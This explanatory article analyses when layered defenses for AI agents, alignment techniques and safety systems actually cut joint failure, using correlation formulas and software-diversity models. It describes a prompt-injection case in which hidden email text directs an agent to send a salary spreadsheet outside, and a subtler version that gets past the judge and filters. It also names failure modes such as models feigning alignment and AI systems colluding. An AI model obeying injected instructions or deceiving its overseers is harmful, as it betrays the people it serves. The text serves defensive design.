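# When defense-in-depth adds real security: different failure modes, different input representations, separate teams

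## Layered defense and the arithmetic of joint failure

Defense-in-depth protects a system with several defenses, called layers, so that an attack succeeds only if it gets past all of them. In nuclear safety, operators try to keep a plant running reliably, but they also install monitoring to catch faults early and prepare an emergency response in case a fault spreads. For information security, the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, describes defense-in-depth as a strategy that combines people, technology and operations to put barriers at many points in an organization.

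AI safety researchers adopted defense-in-depth fairly recently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, contrast it with an older hope of finding one extremely dependable technique, and they note that both Google DeepMind and OpenAI now appeal to it in describing their approach to safety. They illustrate it with the Swiss cheese model from accident research, in which each layer of protection is a slice of cheese and each hole is a failure mode, a condition under which that layer stops working. An accident normally happens only when the holes in all the slices line up.

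Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a program in which a language model plans and carries out actions, to handle its email. The agent reads messages, opens files and sends replies. An attacker could send it a message with hidden text telling it to find the salary spreadsheet and send it to an outside address. This attack, called prompt injection, works if the model treats the text as an instruction from its user. The company therefore checks each proposed action in three ways before it takes effect. A permission limit allows mail only to addresses inside the company. A pattern filter searches the text of the action for listed suspicious strings, such as passwords or commands that delete files. A second language model, the judge, reads the proposed action and judges whether it is harmful.

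The permission limit stops the crude version of the attack. A better version could pass all three layers by using ordinary words and a plausible reason to have the spreadsheet sent to a colleague whose account the attacker already controls.

Browsers with built-in agents already work roughly like this. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a limit on which websites the agent may read or act on, a classifier that checks each page for prompt injection, and a separate model that can veto each proposed action. A fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks, determines where the agent must stop and ask the user first.

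### Structural and heuristic defenses

The permission limit is a structural defense, which restricts what a component can reach or do regardless of the input. No wording in the malicious email can add an outside address to the permitted list. The other two layers, the pattern filter and the judge, are heuristic defenses, which use patterns or learned features to assess whether something looks like an attack. An attacker may get past them by disguising the attack.

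Companies usually describe this distinction in slightly different terms. Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025), in *Google’s Approach for Secure AI Agents*, recommend combining traditional "deterministic" controls with defenses that rely on a model's reasoning, and Microsoft (2025) describes its protection against prompt injection as a mix of deterministic and probabilistic measures. A deterministic defense always gives the same verdict for the same input. Most structural defenses are deterministic, but a deterministic defense need not be structural. The pattern filter is repeatable, but its verdict depends on how the attacker phrases the action. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, studied a real filter made of 174 text-matching rules and points out that an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches.

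Chrome's limit on which websites the agent can use is structural once it is in place, but it depends on a heuristic decision about which sites belong to the task. According to Parker, a gating function makes that decision, and when the agent tries to visit a new site, a variant of the vetoing model checks whether the site is relevant.

Díaz and colleagues argue that neither fixed restrictions nor a model's judgment is enough alone. Fixed restrictions take no account of context, so they either permit some harmful actions or stop the agent from doing useful work. A model's judgment can take context into account, but attackers can manipulate it. This is a sensible explanation of why each kind of layer can fail, but it doesn't establish how often both fail together.

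### How often do all the layers miss?

A layer's miss rate is the share of attacks it fails to stop. The joint miss rate is the share that every layer fails to stop, and this is the number that matters to the company. A false alarm occurs when a layer blocks a harmless input or action. For example, a layer might stop the agent from sending a contract to an outside lawyer even though an employee wanted it sent.

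A layer's miss rate takes some care to measure. Yang tested one rule layer and four judges on 560 agent actions that should have been blocked. One judge sent 47 of them to a human for review instead of giving a verdict. Its miss rate is 1.4% if a reviewer catches those cases and 9.8% if nobody reviews them. Miss rates also depend on the attacks tested. The rule layer's rose to 52.9% on cloud and infrastructure actions that its rules had not been written for.

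People usually argue for layering by multiplying the layers' miss rates. Dung and Mai compare one safety technique that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If harm requires all ten to fail and their failures are independent, the chance of harm is one in ten billion. But if the ten always fail together, the chance is still 10%, ten times that of the single technique. Individual miss rates therefore aren't enough to determine whether the ten layers are safer than the one.

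Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, multiply the failure rates of a model assistant's defenses, using invented but plausible numbers. The assistant alone lets through 40% of attackers who type a malicious instruction directly. Adding an input classifier that misses 30% and an output filter that misses half reduces this to 6%. When the instruction is in a document that the assistant retrieves, the input classifier lowers the figure only from 80% to 76%, because it never receives the document. So even if the layers fail independently, each one helps only against attacks it can detect.

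For two layers there is an exact formula that covers every case between independence and total overlap. Write p₁ and p₂ for the two miss rates. For each attack, record a 1 for a layer that misses it and a 0 for a layer that stops it. The average of the first layer's record is p₁ and the average of the second layer's is p₂. Now multiply the two records together, attack by attack. The product is 1 only where both layers miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. Statisticians define the covariance of two quantities as the average of their product minus the product of their averages, and it follows at once that

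joint miss rate = p₁·p₂ + covariance.

The covariance is awkward to compare across layers, because its possible size depends on the miss rates. Dividing it by the two standard deviations, which for records of ones and zeros are √(p₁(1−p₁)) and √(p₂(1−p₂)), gives the failure correlation, written φ. Turned around,

covariance = φ·√(p₁(1−p₁)·p₂(1−p₂)).

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use this identity to analyze defenses against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. They observe that multiplying the miss rates is the special case in which the correlation, φ, is zero. People who multiply the rates usually don't state this assumption.

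### A thousand attacks

The pattern filter and the judge each miss 10% of attacks, so if 1,000 attacks reach the email agent, each layer lets 100 through. For these two layers, the product p₁·p₂ is 0.01 and the square root in the formula is 0.09, so their joint miss rate now depends only on φ.

| How the two sets of misses relate | φ | Covariance | Attacks that pass both layers | Of the first layer's 100 misses, the second stops |
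|---|---|---|---|---|
| They never overlap | −0.11 | −0.010 | 0 | 100 |
| Independent | 0 | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| They partly coincide | 0.4 | 0.036 | 46 | 54 |
| They coincide fully | 1 | 0.090 | 100 | 0 |

The best case in the table is two layers whose misses never overlap. Together they stop everything, and their covariance is negative, so they do better than independent layers. Designers rarely count on this, but it shows that "independent" describes one point on a scale and doesn't mean "good".

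In the third row, the correlation is a seemingly moderate 0.4, yet 46 attacks get through instead of the 10 that multiplication predicts. A company that relied on the multiplied figure would have underestimated its losses by a factor of more than four. The second layer is still worth having, since it stops 54 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a second layer reduces the number of successful attacks whenever it blocks anything that the first one admits. Positive correlation makes this reduction smaller, but only complete overlap eliminates it.

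Making both layers more accurate does not remove the problem of correlated misses. When two layers have the same miss rate p, the formula implies that the second misses a share p + φ(1−p) of the attacks the first missed. With p at 10% and φ at 0.4, that share is 46%. Cutting both miss rates to 1% lowers it only to about 41%. About 41 attacks in 10,000 would then get past both layers, compared with the one in 10,000 expected from multiplying the miss rates. As long as φ stays at 0.4, the second layer can never stop more than 60% of what gets past the first, however accurate both become.

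Yang's rule layer missed 13.4% of the harmful actions, and one of the judges missed 10.5%. Multiplying these rates gives an expected joint miss rate of about 1.4%, close to the actual 1.3%, or 7 of 560 actions. Multiplication was a poor guide for pairs of judges in the same data. Seven shared misses are also too few to establish that the rules and the judge fail independently, and Yang does not claim that they do.

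Yang also found that adding a set of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a human as misses. But when the rule layer stood behind any three of the four judges, the stack let through the same actions as before, because those judges were already stopping every action the new rules caught. A layer's miss rate measured alone is therefore the wrong number for deciding what the layer adds.

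### Three cautions about the formula

φ can be low even when the weaker layer misses every attack that the stronger one misses. Suppose a judge misses 10% of attacks and a pattern filter misses 50%, including all those the judge misses. The filter then adds nothing, and the joint miss rate is 10%. But φ is only 0.33, because it cannot reach 1 when the miss rates differ. For miss rates p₁ ≤ p₂, its maximum is √(p₁(1−p₂)/(p₂(1−p₁))). Yang therefore reports each correlation alongside its maximum possible value.

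The overlap between each pair of layers does not determine how many attacks pass all three. Suppose that the permission limit also misses 10% of the 1,000 attacks, and that every pair of layers is exactly independent, with 10 shared misses each. Multiplying the three miss rates predicts that one attack passes all three layers. The true number could be anywhere from 0 to 10, depending on whether the pairs share the same misses or different ones. In general, the only guarantee is that the joint miss rate is no higher than the lowest miss rate of any single layer. Finding the actual rate requires testing the assembled stack.

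The formula also requires both layers to receive the same input. Alotaibi and Ahmed stress that this is easy to get wrong. If a researcher builds one prompt to beat the filter and another to beat the judge, two successes show that the same harmful request can get past each layer in some form, but not that any single prompt gets past both. A related problem arises when layers run in sequence, because a layer that rewrites the prompt or adds text to it changes the next layer's input.

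### False alarms add up

An attack gets through only if every layer misses it, but a false alarm in any one layer is enough to block a harmless action. Suppose 1,000 harmless actions reach the pattern filter and the judge, and each layer wrongly blocks 5%, or 50 actions. Together they block about 98 actions if their false alarms are independent, 100 if the false alarms never overlap, and 50 if they coincide fully. Overlap in false alarms therefore means less of the employees' real work is blocked, while overlap in misses exposes the company to more attacks.

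Adding layers quickly increases the share of harmless actions that get blocked. In Dung and Mai's example, ten independent layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together stop nearly all of them. If each layer also blocked 5% of harmless actions, the ten together would block about 40%. An operator could require two layers to agree before blocking anything, but an attacker would then need to fool only enough layers to prevent agreement, which in a two-layer system means one.

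The total false alarm rate can be higher than the arithmetic suggests. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated from separate measurements that their stack of seven safeguards would refuse 60% of harmless requests, but the assembled stack refused 83%. Although a company would be unlikely to sell such an extreme configuration, the result shows that operators have to measure false alarms on the whole stack, just as they do misses.

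Advice on layering often assumes that layers fail independently. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents (2026)*, for example, recommends several independent controls, "each covering the failure modes of the others". Independence is hard to achieve, and adding more controls does not provide it. Layers might come closer to it if they fail in different ways, read different representations of the input (such as raw text or a proposed action), and are maintained by separate teams. One view is that separate layers tend to fail together regardless, because some attacks are hard for any layer to stop. Another is that deliberate differences between layers reduce the overlap enough to make the layers worth adding. A third is that a capable attacker who adapts to the defenses cancels the benefit.

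## The view that separate layers tend to fail together

Suppose the company buys a second judge for its email agent from another vendor, and the two vendors have never been in contact. If the first judge misses an attack, the second is more likely than usual to miss it too, because the first failure is a sign that the attack is hard to spot. This is true even if the vendors haven't made the same mistake, as long as some attacks are harder to spot than others.

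The same reasoning applies to physical machinery. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, describes an emergency cooling system with two similar pumps, either of which is enough on its own. If one pump fails to start, conditions are probably hard on pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail too. In the extreme case, some conditions stop every such pump and all other conditions stop none, so the second pump adds nothing. Littlewood's software example is a computer-controlled aircraft landing in severe wind shear, which any programmer will find harder to get right than level flight in good weather.

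Failures with a common cause can make a whole system much less reliable. Littlewood cites a 1981 analysis of hardware that needs two of its three components to work. Sparse data suggested that when one component failed, a common cause had also disabled others in 7% to 40% of cases. To keep the system's failure rate below 1 in 1,000, each component would realistically have to fail less than 5 times in 1,000, compared with 18 times in 1,000 if the components failed independently.

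### The Eckhardt–Lee model

In the 1980s, some engineers tried to make software more reliable by having separate teams write several versions of the same program. They often assumed that versions written independently would fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this doesn't follow.

In their model, both the input and the program are chosen at random. The input comes from everything the program might have to handle, and the program comes from all the versions that programmers might have written. They define the difficulty of an input x, θ(x), as the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on x. If θ(x) = 0.3, 30% of the possible versions would fail on that input.

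Now pick two versions independently. For a fixed input x, each fails with chance θ(x), and learning that one failed reveals nothing about the other. The chance that both fail on x is therefore θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs, and writing E for the average, gives

joint failure rate = E[θ²].

Each version on its own has an expected failure rate of E[θ], so someone who assumes independence would predict E[θ]². The variance of θ, which measures how much it differs between inputs, is by definition E[θ²] − E[θ]². Rearranging gives

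joint failure rate = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

This has the same form as the general formula for two layers. Here the covariance, averaged over all pairs of versions that might be picked, equals Var(θ). A variance is an average of squares, so it can't be negative, and this one is zero only if the difficulty θ is the same for essentially every input.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each coin has a 0.4 chance of landing tails under one condition and a 0.6 chance under another. Someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so if they were independent, both would land tails in 25% of tosses. They actually do so in 26%, the average of 0.4² and 0.6², because they share a condition that the observer can't see, even though neither coin affects the other.

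They also warn against assuming that rare failures must be independent. If every version handles most inputs correctly and a few versions fail on a small group of inputs, θ is low everywhere but still varies, so the failures are dependent even though they are rare.

Much of the confusion comes from the word "independent", which can mean that two teams never communicate, that two versions fail independently on any given input, or that they fail independently on an input nobody has seen yet. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that the model assumes the first two, which even advocates of separate development might regard as an unattainable ideal. Even then, the versions do not fail independently on an unseen input. Real vendors are likely to fall short of the ideal, for example by fine-tuning their judges from the same base model, which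 would add to the shared failures that difficult inputs already cause.

### A worked example

Suppose that 90% of attacks are easy to stop and 10% are hard. A randomly developed layer misses an easy attack with a chance of 0.001 and a hard one with a chance of 0.1. Its expected miss rate is

E[θ] = 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109.

Squaring this gives the joint miss rate under independence, about 0.00012. The true joint miss rate is

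E[θ²] = 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.1² ≈ 0.0010,

which is about eight times higher. The numbers for a million attacks show why.

| Type of attack | Attacks | Each layer misses | Both layers miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900,000 | 900 | about 1 |
| Hard | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 10,900 | about 1,001 |
| All, if failures were independent | 1,000,000 | 10,900 | about 119 |

Within each type of attack, the two layers fail independently. But about 92% of the attacks that get past the first layer are hard, compared with 10% of the attacks it receives. The second layer therefore misses 9.2% of what the first let through, instead of its usual 1.1%.

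It is still a useful layer because it stops more than 90% of those attacks, but it would be a mistake to expect it to stop 99%. The failure correlation, φ, is only about 0.08, but when miss rates are this low, even a weak correlation can account for most of the joint misses.

Improving the layers on easy attacks would barely help. If both vendors eliminated every miss on the easy 90%, joint misses would fall from about 1,001 to 1,000. Halving each layer's chance of missing a hard attack would cut them to about 251. Littlewood raises a related worry that general work on hardware reliability might not address the shared causes of failure, though he found little hard evidence either way.

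Adding layers also reduces misses less than multiplying their miss rates would suggest. A third layer from the same population would cut the joint misses from about 1,001 to about 100, while multiplying the three rates would give about one. If some attacks defeat every layer that anyone in the population would build, the joint miss rate can't fall below the share of those attacks, however many such layers are added.

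Eckhardt and Lee calculated how many versions of a program a majority-voting system would need to get its failure rate below one in a billion. With an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000 per version, five would be enough if the versions failed independently, but their model required seventeen. They had no data on how the share of versions that fail varies from input to input in real software, so they assumed a distribution that seemed reasonable to them, in which no input caused more than 10% of versions to fail.

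The size of the gap depends entirely on that distribution. Littlewood and colleagues give a deliberately artificial example in which 99% of inputs cause no version to fail, while the two most troublesome inputs cause 60% and 70% of versions to fail. The joint failure rate is 0.0037, about 110 times what it would be if versions failed independently, and a second version prevents only about a third of the first one's failures.

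### How far the model reaches

The theorem is about averages over pairs of versions. A particular pair can do better than the average, and Eckhardt and Lee mention that two versions might never fail on the same input. A company that has bought two judges therefore can't use the theorem to work out how much those two judges' failures overlap. It also can't easily estimate θ. Littlewood and colleagues note that this would require many separately developed versions, and a real project might have two or three.

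The model also draws both versions from the same population. Littlewood and colleagues stress that difficulty depends on how people build the software, so changing the method can change which inputs are hard. A polite, plausible email may be hard for two language-model judges to catch, but a permission limit would easily stop it. A later model by Littlewood and Miller gives each method its own θ, so the covariance can be negative.

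For layers built in broadly the same way, though, the argument is hard to reject, because claiming that they fail independently amounts to claiming that all attacks are equally hard to stop. The Knight–Leveson experiment of 1986, in which 27 separately written programs failed together far more often than independence predicts, is consistent with the model. The amount of overlap must be measured, since the mathematics can't supply it.

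### Why testing can't confirm independence for rare failures

Measuring how often layers fail together is practical when failures are common. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that it is infeasible when a system must be as reliable as flight-control software, which they take to mean fewer than one failure in ten million hours.

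Suppose three versions of a control program vote on each output, so that the system fails when at least two are wrong. Each version fails once in a million runs, and the program runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, the chance of a system failure in any hour is about 1 in 100 million. Without that assumption, the same failure rates are compatible with anything from zero to about 1 in 100, so almost all of the apparent safety comes from assuming independence.

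Testing the assumption is as hard as testing the whole system. The system fails whenever two versions fail together, so joint failures of any pair must be at least as rare as the system failures engineers are trying to rule out. A more elaborate model could predict the joint failure rate from quantities that are easier to measure, but engineers would then have to check its predictions about failures too rare to observe.

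A long test with no joint failures can therefore mislead. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so an independent pair would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the true rate of joint failure were a thousand times higher, or once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would still have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failures, and engineers might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. Tests can refute independence when joint failures are frequent enough to observe, but they can't confirm it at very low failure rates.

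Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't establish that redundant software achieves extreme reliability, though they don't conclude that it is useless. Experiments also can't establish how it compares with alternatives such as formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. The choice between them has to depend on extrapolation or some other kind of reasoning.

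The number of tests needed limits what anyone can claim about rare attacks. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that it takes about 4,600 consecutive tests without a failure to be 99% confident that a system's failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, a run that long without a failure would have only about a 1% chance. Showing that the rate is ten times lower takes about ten times as many tests.

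Suppose the company has two layers that each miss 1% of attacks and multiplies the rates to get a joint miss rate of 1 in 10,000. To support that figure by testing alone, it would need to run about 46,000 attacks and have none get past both layers. With 560 test cases, the number Yang used, even a perfect result would support only the claim that the joint miss rate is below about 0.8%. Supporting the figure of one in ten billion that Dung and Mai use to illustrate ten independent techniques would take about 46 billion tests.

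The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the attacks the system will face. That assumption is more plausible for a reactor's protection system than for an email agent, whose attackers choose what to send.

Butler and Finelli's argument is weaker against more modest claims. For example, Yang's 560 cases were enough to show the overlap between judges. The problem arises when someone uses such layers to argue that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

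### Do AI alignment techniques share failure modes?

When direct tests are impossible, researchers can reason about the conditions under which each layer would fail. Dung and Mai did this for alignment techniques, methods of making an AI system behave as its developers intend. They posted their analysis in October 2025 and published it in conference proceedings in July 2026.

They chose seven techniques. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model toward answers that human raters prefer, and its variant RLAIF uses AI raters that follow written principles. In weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Iterated amplification has a person break a task into parts for weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the combined results. Representation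 engineering finds and alters the activity inside a model that corresponds to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own.

Dung and Mai then asked whether each technique might fail under each of seven conditions. Their ratings come out as follows.

| Failure mode | Techniques that might fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
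| Developers won't or can't bear the cost of the technique | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models start pretending to be aligned early in training | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | None |
| AI systems collude with each other | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
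| Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes broad misbehavior | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Models generalize from alignment training in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | None |

The overlap is greatest among the techniques that are easiest to adopt. RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization have identical ratings, and RLHF differs from them only in that collusion between AI systems can't affect it, because humans supply the feedback. A developer who used all three would still be exposed to five of the seven failure modes. Dung and Mai say the three overlap because they all adjust a model after the same kind of initial training and need someone or something to evaluate its output.

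The less exposed techniques are mostly expensive or undeveloped. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few failure modes in the table, but one is that developers may be unwilling to pay for these techniques. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better than most pairs, and they share only one failure mode in the table, dangerous generalization. Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them.

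Dung and Mai reached these ratings by argument, drawing on published research. For example, they judged that RLAIF wouldn't prevent narrow training from causing broad misbehavior because it changes a model in much the same way as RLHF, and researchers had already seen the problem in models trained with RLHF. Some ratings differ between the table and the text. They rate iterated amplification as safe from both pretended alignment and collusion in the table, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. They rate Scientist AI as unclear on extreme capabilities in the table, but as vulnerable in the text. They describe the whole analysis as exploratory and uncertain.

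Even if every rating were correct, the table couldn't give a joint failure rate. Two techniques share a failure mode if each has a non-negligible chance of failing under the same condition, but they need not fail together. Suppose models pretend to be aligned in one of every ten AI projects, and two techniques each fail in 20% of those projects and in no others. Each technique then fails 2% of the time overall. Their joint failure rate could be anything from zero to 2%, and if they fail independently within the affected projects, it is 0.4%. That is ten times the 0.04% predicted by multiplying their overall rates because, as in the Eckhardt–Lee model, the same condition makes both techniques more likely to fail.

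The table also doesn't show how likely each condition is, so counting failure modes could make a technique with one probable weakness look better than a technique with three unlikely ones. It covers only methods for training and designing models. Dung and Mai deliberately left out monitoring and other measures that limit the harm a badly aligned model can do, so their results don't directly apply to layers such as the email agent's judge.

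Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often favor a technique that fails in unusual ways over a more reliable one that fails when the others do, which fits the arithmetic of joint failure. But a technique adds a layer only if developers can combine it with the others, and it is uncertain whether they can do this with several of the most distinctive techniques. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a model acquires its abilities and its alignment in the same process, but developers now teach most abilities first. Scientist AI would need a different kind of training altogether.

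## The view that deliberate differences make layers worth adding

Designers can try to reduce shared failures by building each layer differently. In 1989, Littlewood and Miller extended the Eckhardt–Lee model to versions built with different development methods. A method is the set of constraints on the developers, such as a required programming language or way of testing. The intuition, according to Littlewood and colleagues, is that inputs that are difficult for one team may be easier for another.

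Each method now has its own difficulty for an input x, written θA(x) for method A and θB(x) for method B. If the two teams work independently, averaging the product of the two difficulties over all inputs gives

joint failure rate = E[θA·θB] = E[θA]·E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

If both teams use the same method, the covariance becomes the variance of θ, which is the Eckhardt–Lee result. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when inputs that are hard under one method tend to be easy under the other, and the two programs then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

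In the earlier example, each layer missed hard attacks with probability 0.1 and easy ones with probability 0.001, and the same 10% of attacks were hard for both layers. Suppose instead that the second vendor uses a method for which a different 10% are hard. A million attacks would then divide as follows.

| Type of attack | Attacks | Layer A misses | Layer B misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
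| Hard for A only | 100,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Hard for B only | 100,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 10 |
| Easy for both | 800,000 | 800 | 800 | about 1 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 10,900 | 10,900 | about 21 |

The joint miss rate is about 0.00002, compared with 0.00012 for independent layers and 0.0010 for two layers built by the same method, even though neither layer is more accurate than before.

The company benefits even if some attacks are hard for both layers. If 50,000 attacks are hard for both, about 511 get past both, roughly half as many as with a single method. If 10,000 are hard for both, the overlap expected by chance alone, about 119 get past both, the same as for independent layers.

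Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation in data from two experiments, and it was positive for the Knight–Leveson programs and negative for programs from an experiment in which researchers had planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues call the negative case rather contrived. Establishing it took 13 programs from one method and 29 from the other, far more than a real project would have. They expect the correlation to be positive in practice, but expect different methods to reduce it.

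### A different layer can still be a worse choice

Suppose layer B misses 90% of the attacks that are hard for it and 20% of all others. Its hardest attacks still differ from layer A's, and its covariance with A is negative. But out of a million attacks, about 2,250 would get past both A and B, compared with about 1,001 for two layers built by method A, because B is so weak overall that it misses more of A's hard attacks than another A layer would.

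Littlewood and colleagues point out that two inferior methods can beat a pair chosen from the two best if their failures differ enough, so a company has to consider accuracy and difference together. A mixed pair can't have a higher expected joint failure rate than both single-method pairs, because E[θA·θB] is never more than the geometric mean of E[θA²] and E[θB²].

With more layers, it helps to use each method about equally often. If a company wants five layers and has three equally good methods, using them two, two and one times is better than using one of them three times. This assumes that one working layer is enough to stop an attack. If the company blocks an action only when two out of three layers flag it, using different methods can make the system worse.

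### Separation, forced diversity and tailored diversity

*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) distinguishes three approaches to making layers different, according to the best result each could achieve.

Separation means isolating the layers from shared causes of failure, for example with separate power supplies or development teams that don't communicate. At best, the layers would then fail independently, but designers shouldn't expect this because the layers still receive the same inputs.

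With forced diversity, designers accept that layers will share some influences and try to make those influences affect each layer differently. A manager might require two teams to use different algorithms, hoping the teams will make different mistakes on the same difficult requirements. In the Littlewood–Miller model, which describes this case, the layers' failures can be negatively correlated, and in theory the layers might never fail together.

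Tailored diversity requires knowing what each layer is weak against. For example, an engineer could pair two hardware components that are most reliable at different temperatures. In layered security, each layer should be especially strong against the attacks most likely to get past the others. Ideally, no attack would get past every layer, though Littlewood and Strigini think this may be unattainable.

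The same precaution can be valuable against one threat and useless against another. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the internet's 13 root name servers, which help computers find the addresses of websites. Placing the servers far apart makes it very unlikely that fires or floods would disable them all. If each server has its own strong password, guessing all the passwords takes about 13 times as much work as guessing one. But if the servers share a software flaw, an attacker who finds it can get into them all with little extra effort. And if corrupting one server is enough to subvert the rest, adding servers only gives the attacker more targets.

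Running copies of the email agent's judge in two data centers protects against a power cut but not against an email that fools the judge.

### Why use probability for deliberate attacks?

Some security specialists object that these models treat attacks as random when attackers choose them deliberately. Littlewood and Strigini reply that engineers once made the same objection about software. A program with a bug fails every time the same conditions occur, so the bug itself isn't random. But operators don't know when those conditions will next occur, so they need probability to describe the failures.

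An attacker knows what he is trying to do, but the defender doesn't know which attack will come next or whether it will succeed. Many of these uncertainties concern events that happen only once, so Littlewood and Strigini interpret the probabilities as degrees of belief, which don't require repeated trials.

They agree that intent matters in other ways. Once intruders find a hole, they may exploit it intensively until someone fixes it, so the time until the first new intrusion needs a different model from the intrusions that follow. Estimates are also much better for vandalism by large numbers of people, which produces plenty of data, than for a single attack by a hostile government, which gives statisticians almost nothing to extrapolate from.

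Even rough probabilities can show that one design is better than another across a wide range of assumptions, and they make an expert's reasoning easier to criticize. These are good reasons to use probability, but they don't make last year's miss rate a reliable guide to next year's attacks.

### Choosing layers by the attacks they miss

Littlewood and Strigini apply the covariance formula to intrusion detectors, which look for signs of attack on a computer or network. A company that wants two detectors might simply buy the two with the lowest miss rates. They recommend estimating each detector's miss rate separately for each type of attack. If the detectors fail independently within each type, then

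joint miss rate = the sum, over all types, of (share of attacks of that type) × (A's miss rate on it) × (B's miss rate on it).

The independence assumption holds automatically if one layer either stops every attack of a given type or misses every one. Structural defenses often work this way.

Suppose the email agent faces 1,000 attacks. Half are persuasive requests to mail data outside the company, which the permission limit always blocks. The other half are crude attempts to delete shared files, which the limit doesn't cover. A judge misses 18% of the persuasive requests and 2% of the crude attempts.

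| Defense | Persuasive requests missed (of 500) | Crude attempts missed (of 500) | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Permission limit | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Two similar judges, independent within each type | about 16 | about 0 | about 16 |
| One judge and the permission limit | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The permission limit misses half of all attacks, so it would rank last among the individual layers. Adding it to the judge is still better than adding a second judge.

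The result for the judge and the limit is also more certain. Two judges could let through as many as 100 attacks if they failed on exactly the same ones. Littlewood and Strigini give an upper bound that doesn't assume independence and uses the lower of the two layers' miss rates for each type of attack. The bound is 10% for the two judges and 1% for the judge and the limit.

This method requires detailed test results, but Littlewood and Strigini found that evaluators of intrusion detectors often reported only averages. The types also need to include operating conditions that could weaken both layers. For example, heavy network traffic might make two otherwise different detectors miss the same attack.

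### Three conditions for useful differences

Designers often don't have miss rates for each type of attack, so they look for differences between layers they can check in advance. Nuclear engineers have done this for decades. *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (Preckshot, 1994) describes how to find design weaknesses that could disable several parts of a computer-based protection system at once. Engineers in this field distinguish six kinds of diversity: human, design, software, functional, signal and equipment.

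Guidelines that the US nuclear regulator issued in 1996 come close to combining the three conditions of different failure modes, different input representations and separate teams. According to a book from National Academies Press, two digital systems could satisfy the guidelines by differing in programming language, hardware, function, signal and design, including the design team, and the regulator would then assume that they were diverse enough. Function, signal and design team correspond roughly to the three conditions. However, the guidelines concern reactor equipment, and they set a rule for reviewers rather than report a measured failure rate.

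**Different failure modes** protect against a single condition that disables every layer. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) cites the North American blackout of 2003, in which backup systems failed in the same way as the primary systems. Dung and Mai apply similar reasoning to AI alignment techniques. Different failure modes don't help if designers overlook a shared condition, or if an attack triggers two of them at once. The earlier request to send salaries to a colleague's compromised account could trigger two by exploiting one weakness in the permission limit and another in the judge.

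**Different input representations** protect against information that is missing or misleading in one form. *Design Diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes a reactor protection system in which one channel measures temperature and the other pressure. A faulty temperature sensor can't affect the pressure channel, and the two teams have to solve different problems. For the email agent, one layer could read the incoming message while another reads only the proposed action, so that hidden instructions in the message never reach the second layer.

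This doesn't help if the attack looks ordinary in both forms, or if both forms come from the same corrupted source. Different sensors can also miss the same thing. Bloomfield and colleagues tested a self-driving golf cart that used a laser distance sensor to cover its camera's blind spot. In one laboratory test, the laser sensor also failed to detect an obstacle there, or measured its distance poorly. Littlewood and colleagues reject the assumption that temperature and pressure channels fail independently, because a situation difficult for one team may also be difficult for the other.

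**Separate teams** protect against shared misunderstandings, habits and code. But teams that never meet can still work from the same faulty specification. They may also communicate indirectly, as when one team finds an error and the project manager sends everyone a correction. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend a different kind of separation, between a machine-learning system's developers and its testers. This may help find mistakes, but it doesn't make two layers' mistakes different.

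Littlewood and colleagues distinguish differences in how people build systems, in the finished systems, and in when those systems fail. Separate teams are an example of the first, and different input representations of the second. Both reduce the joint miss rate only if they lead the layers to miss different attacks. Different failure modes are more directly related to which attacks each layer misses, but layers with different failure modes can still miss the same attack.

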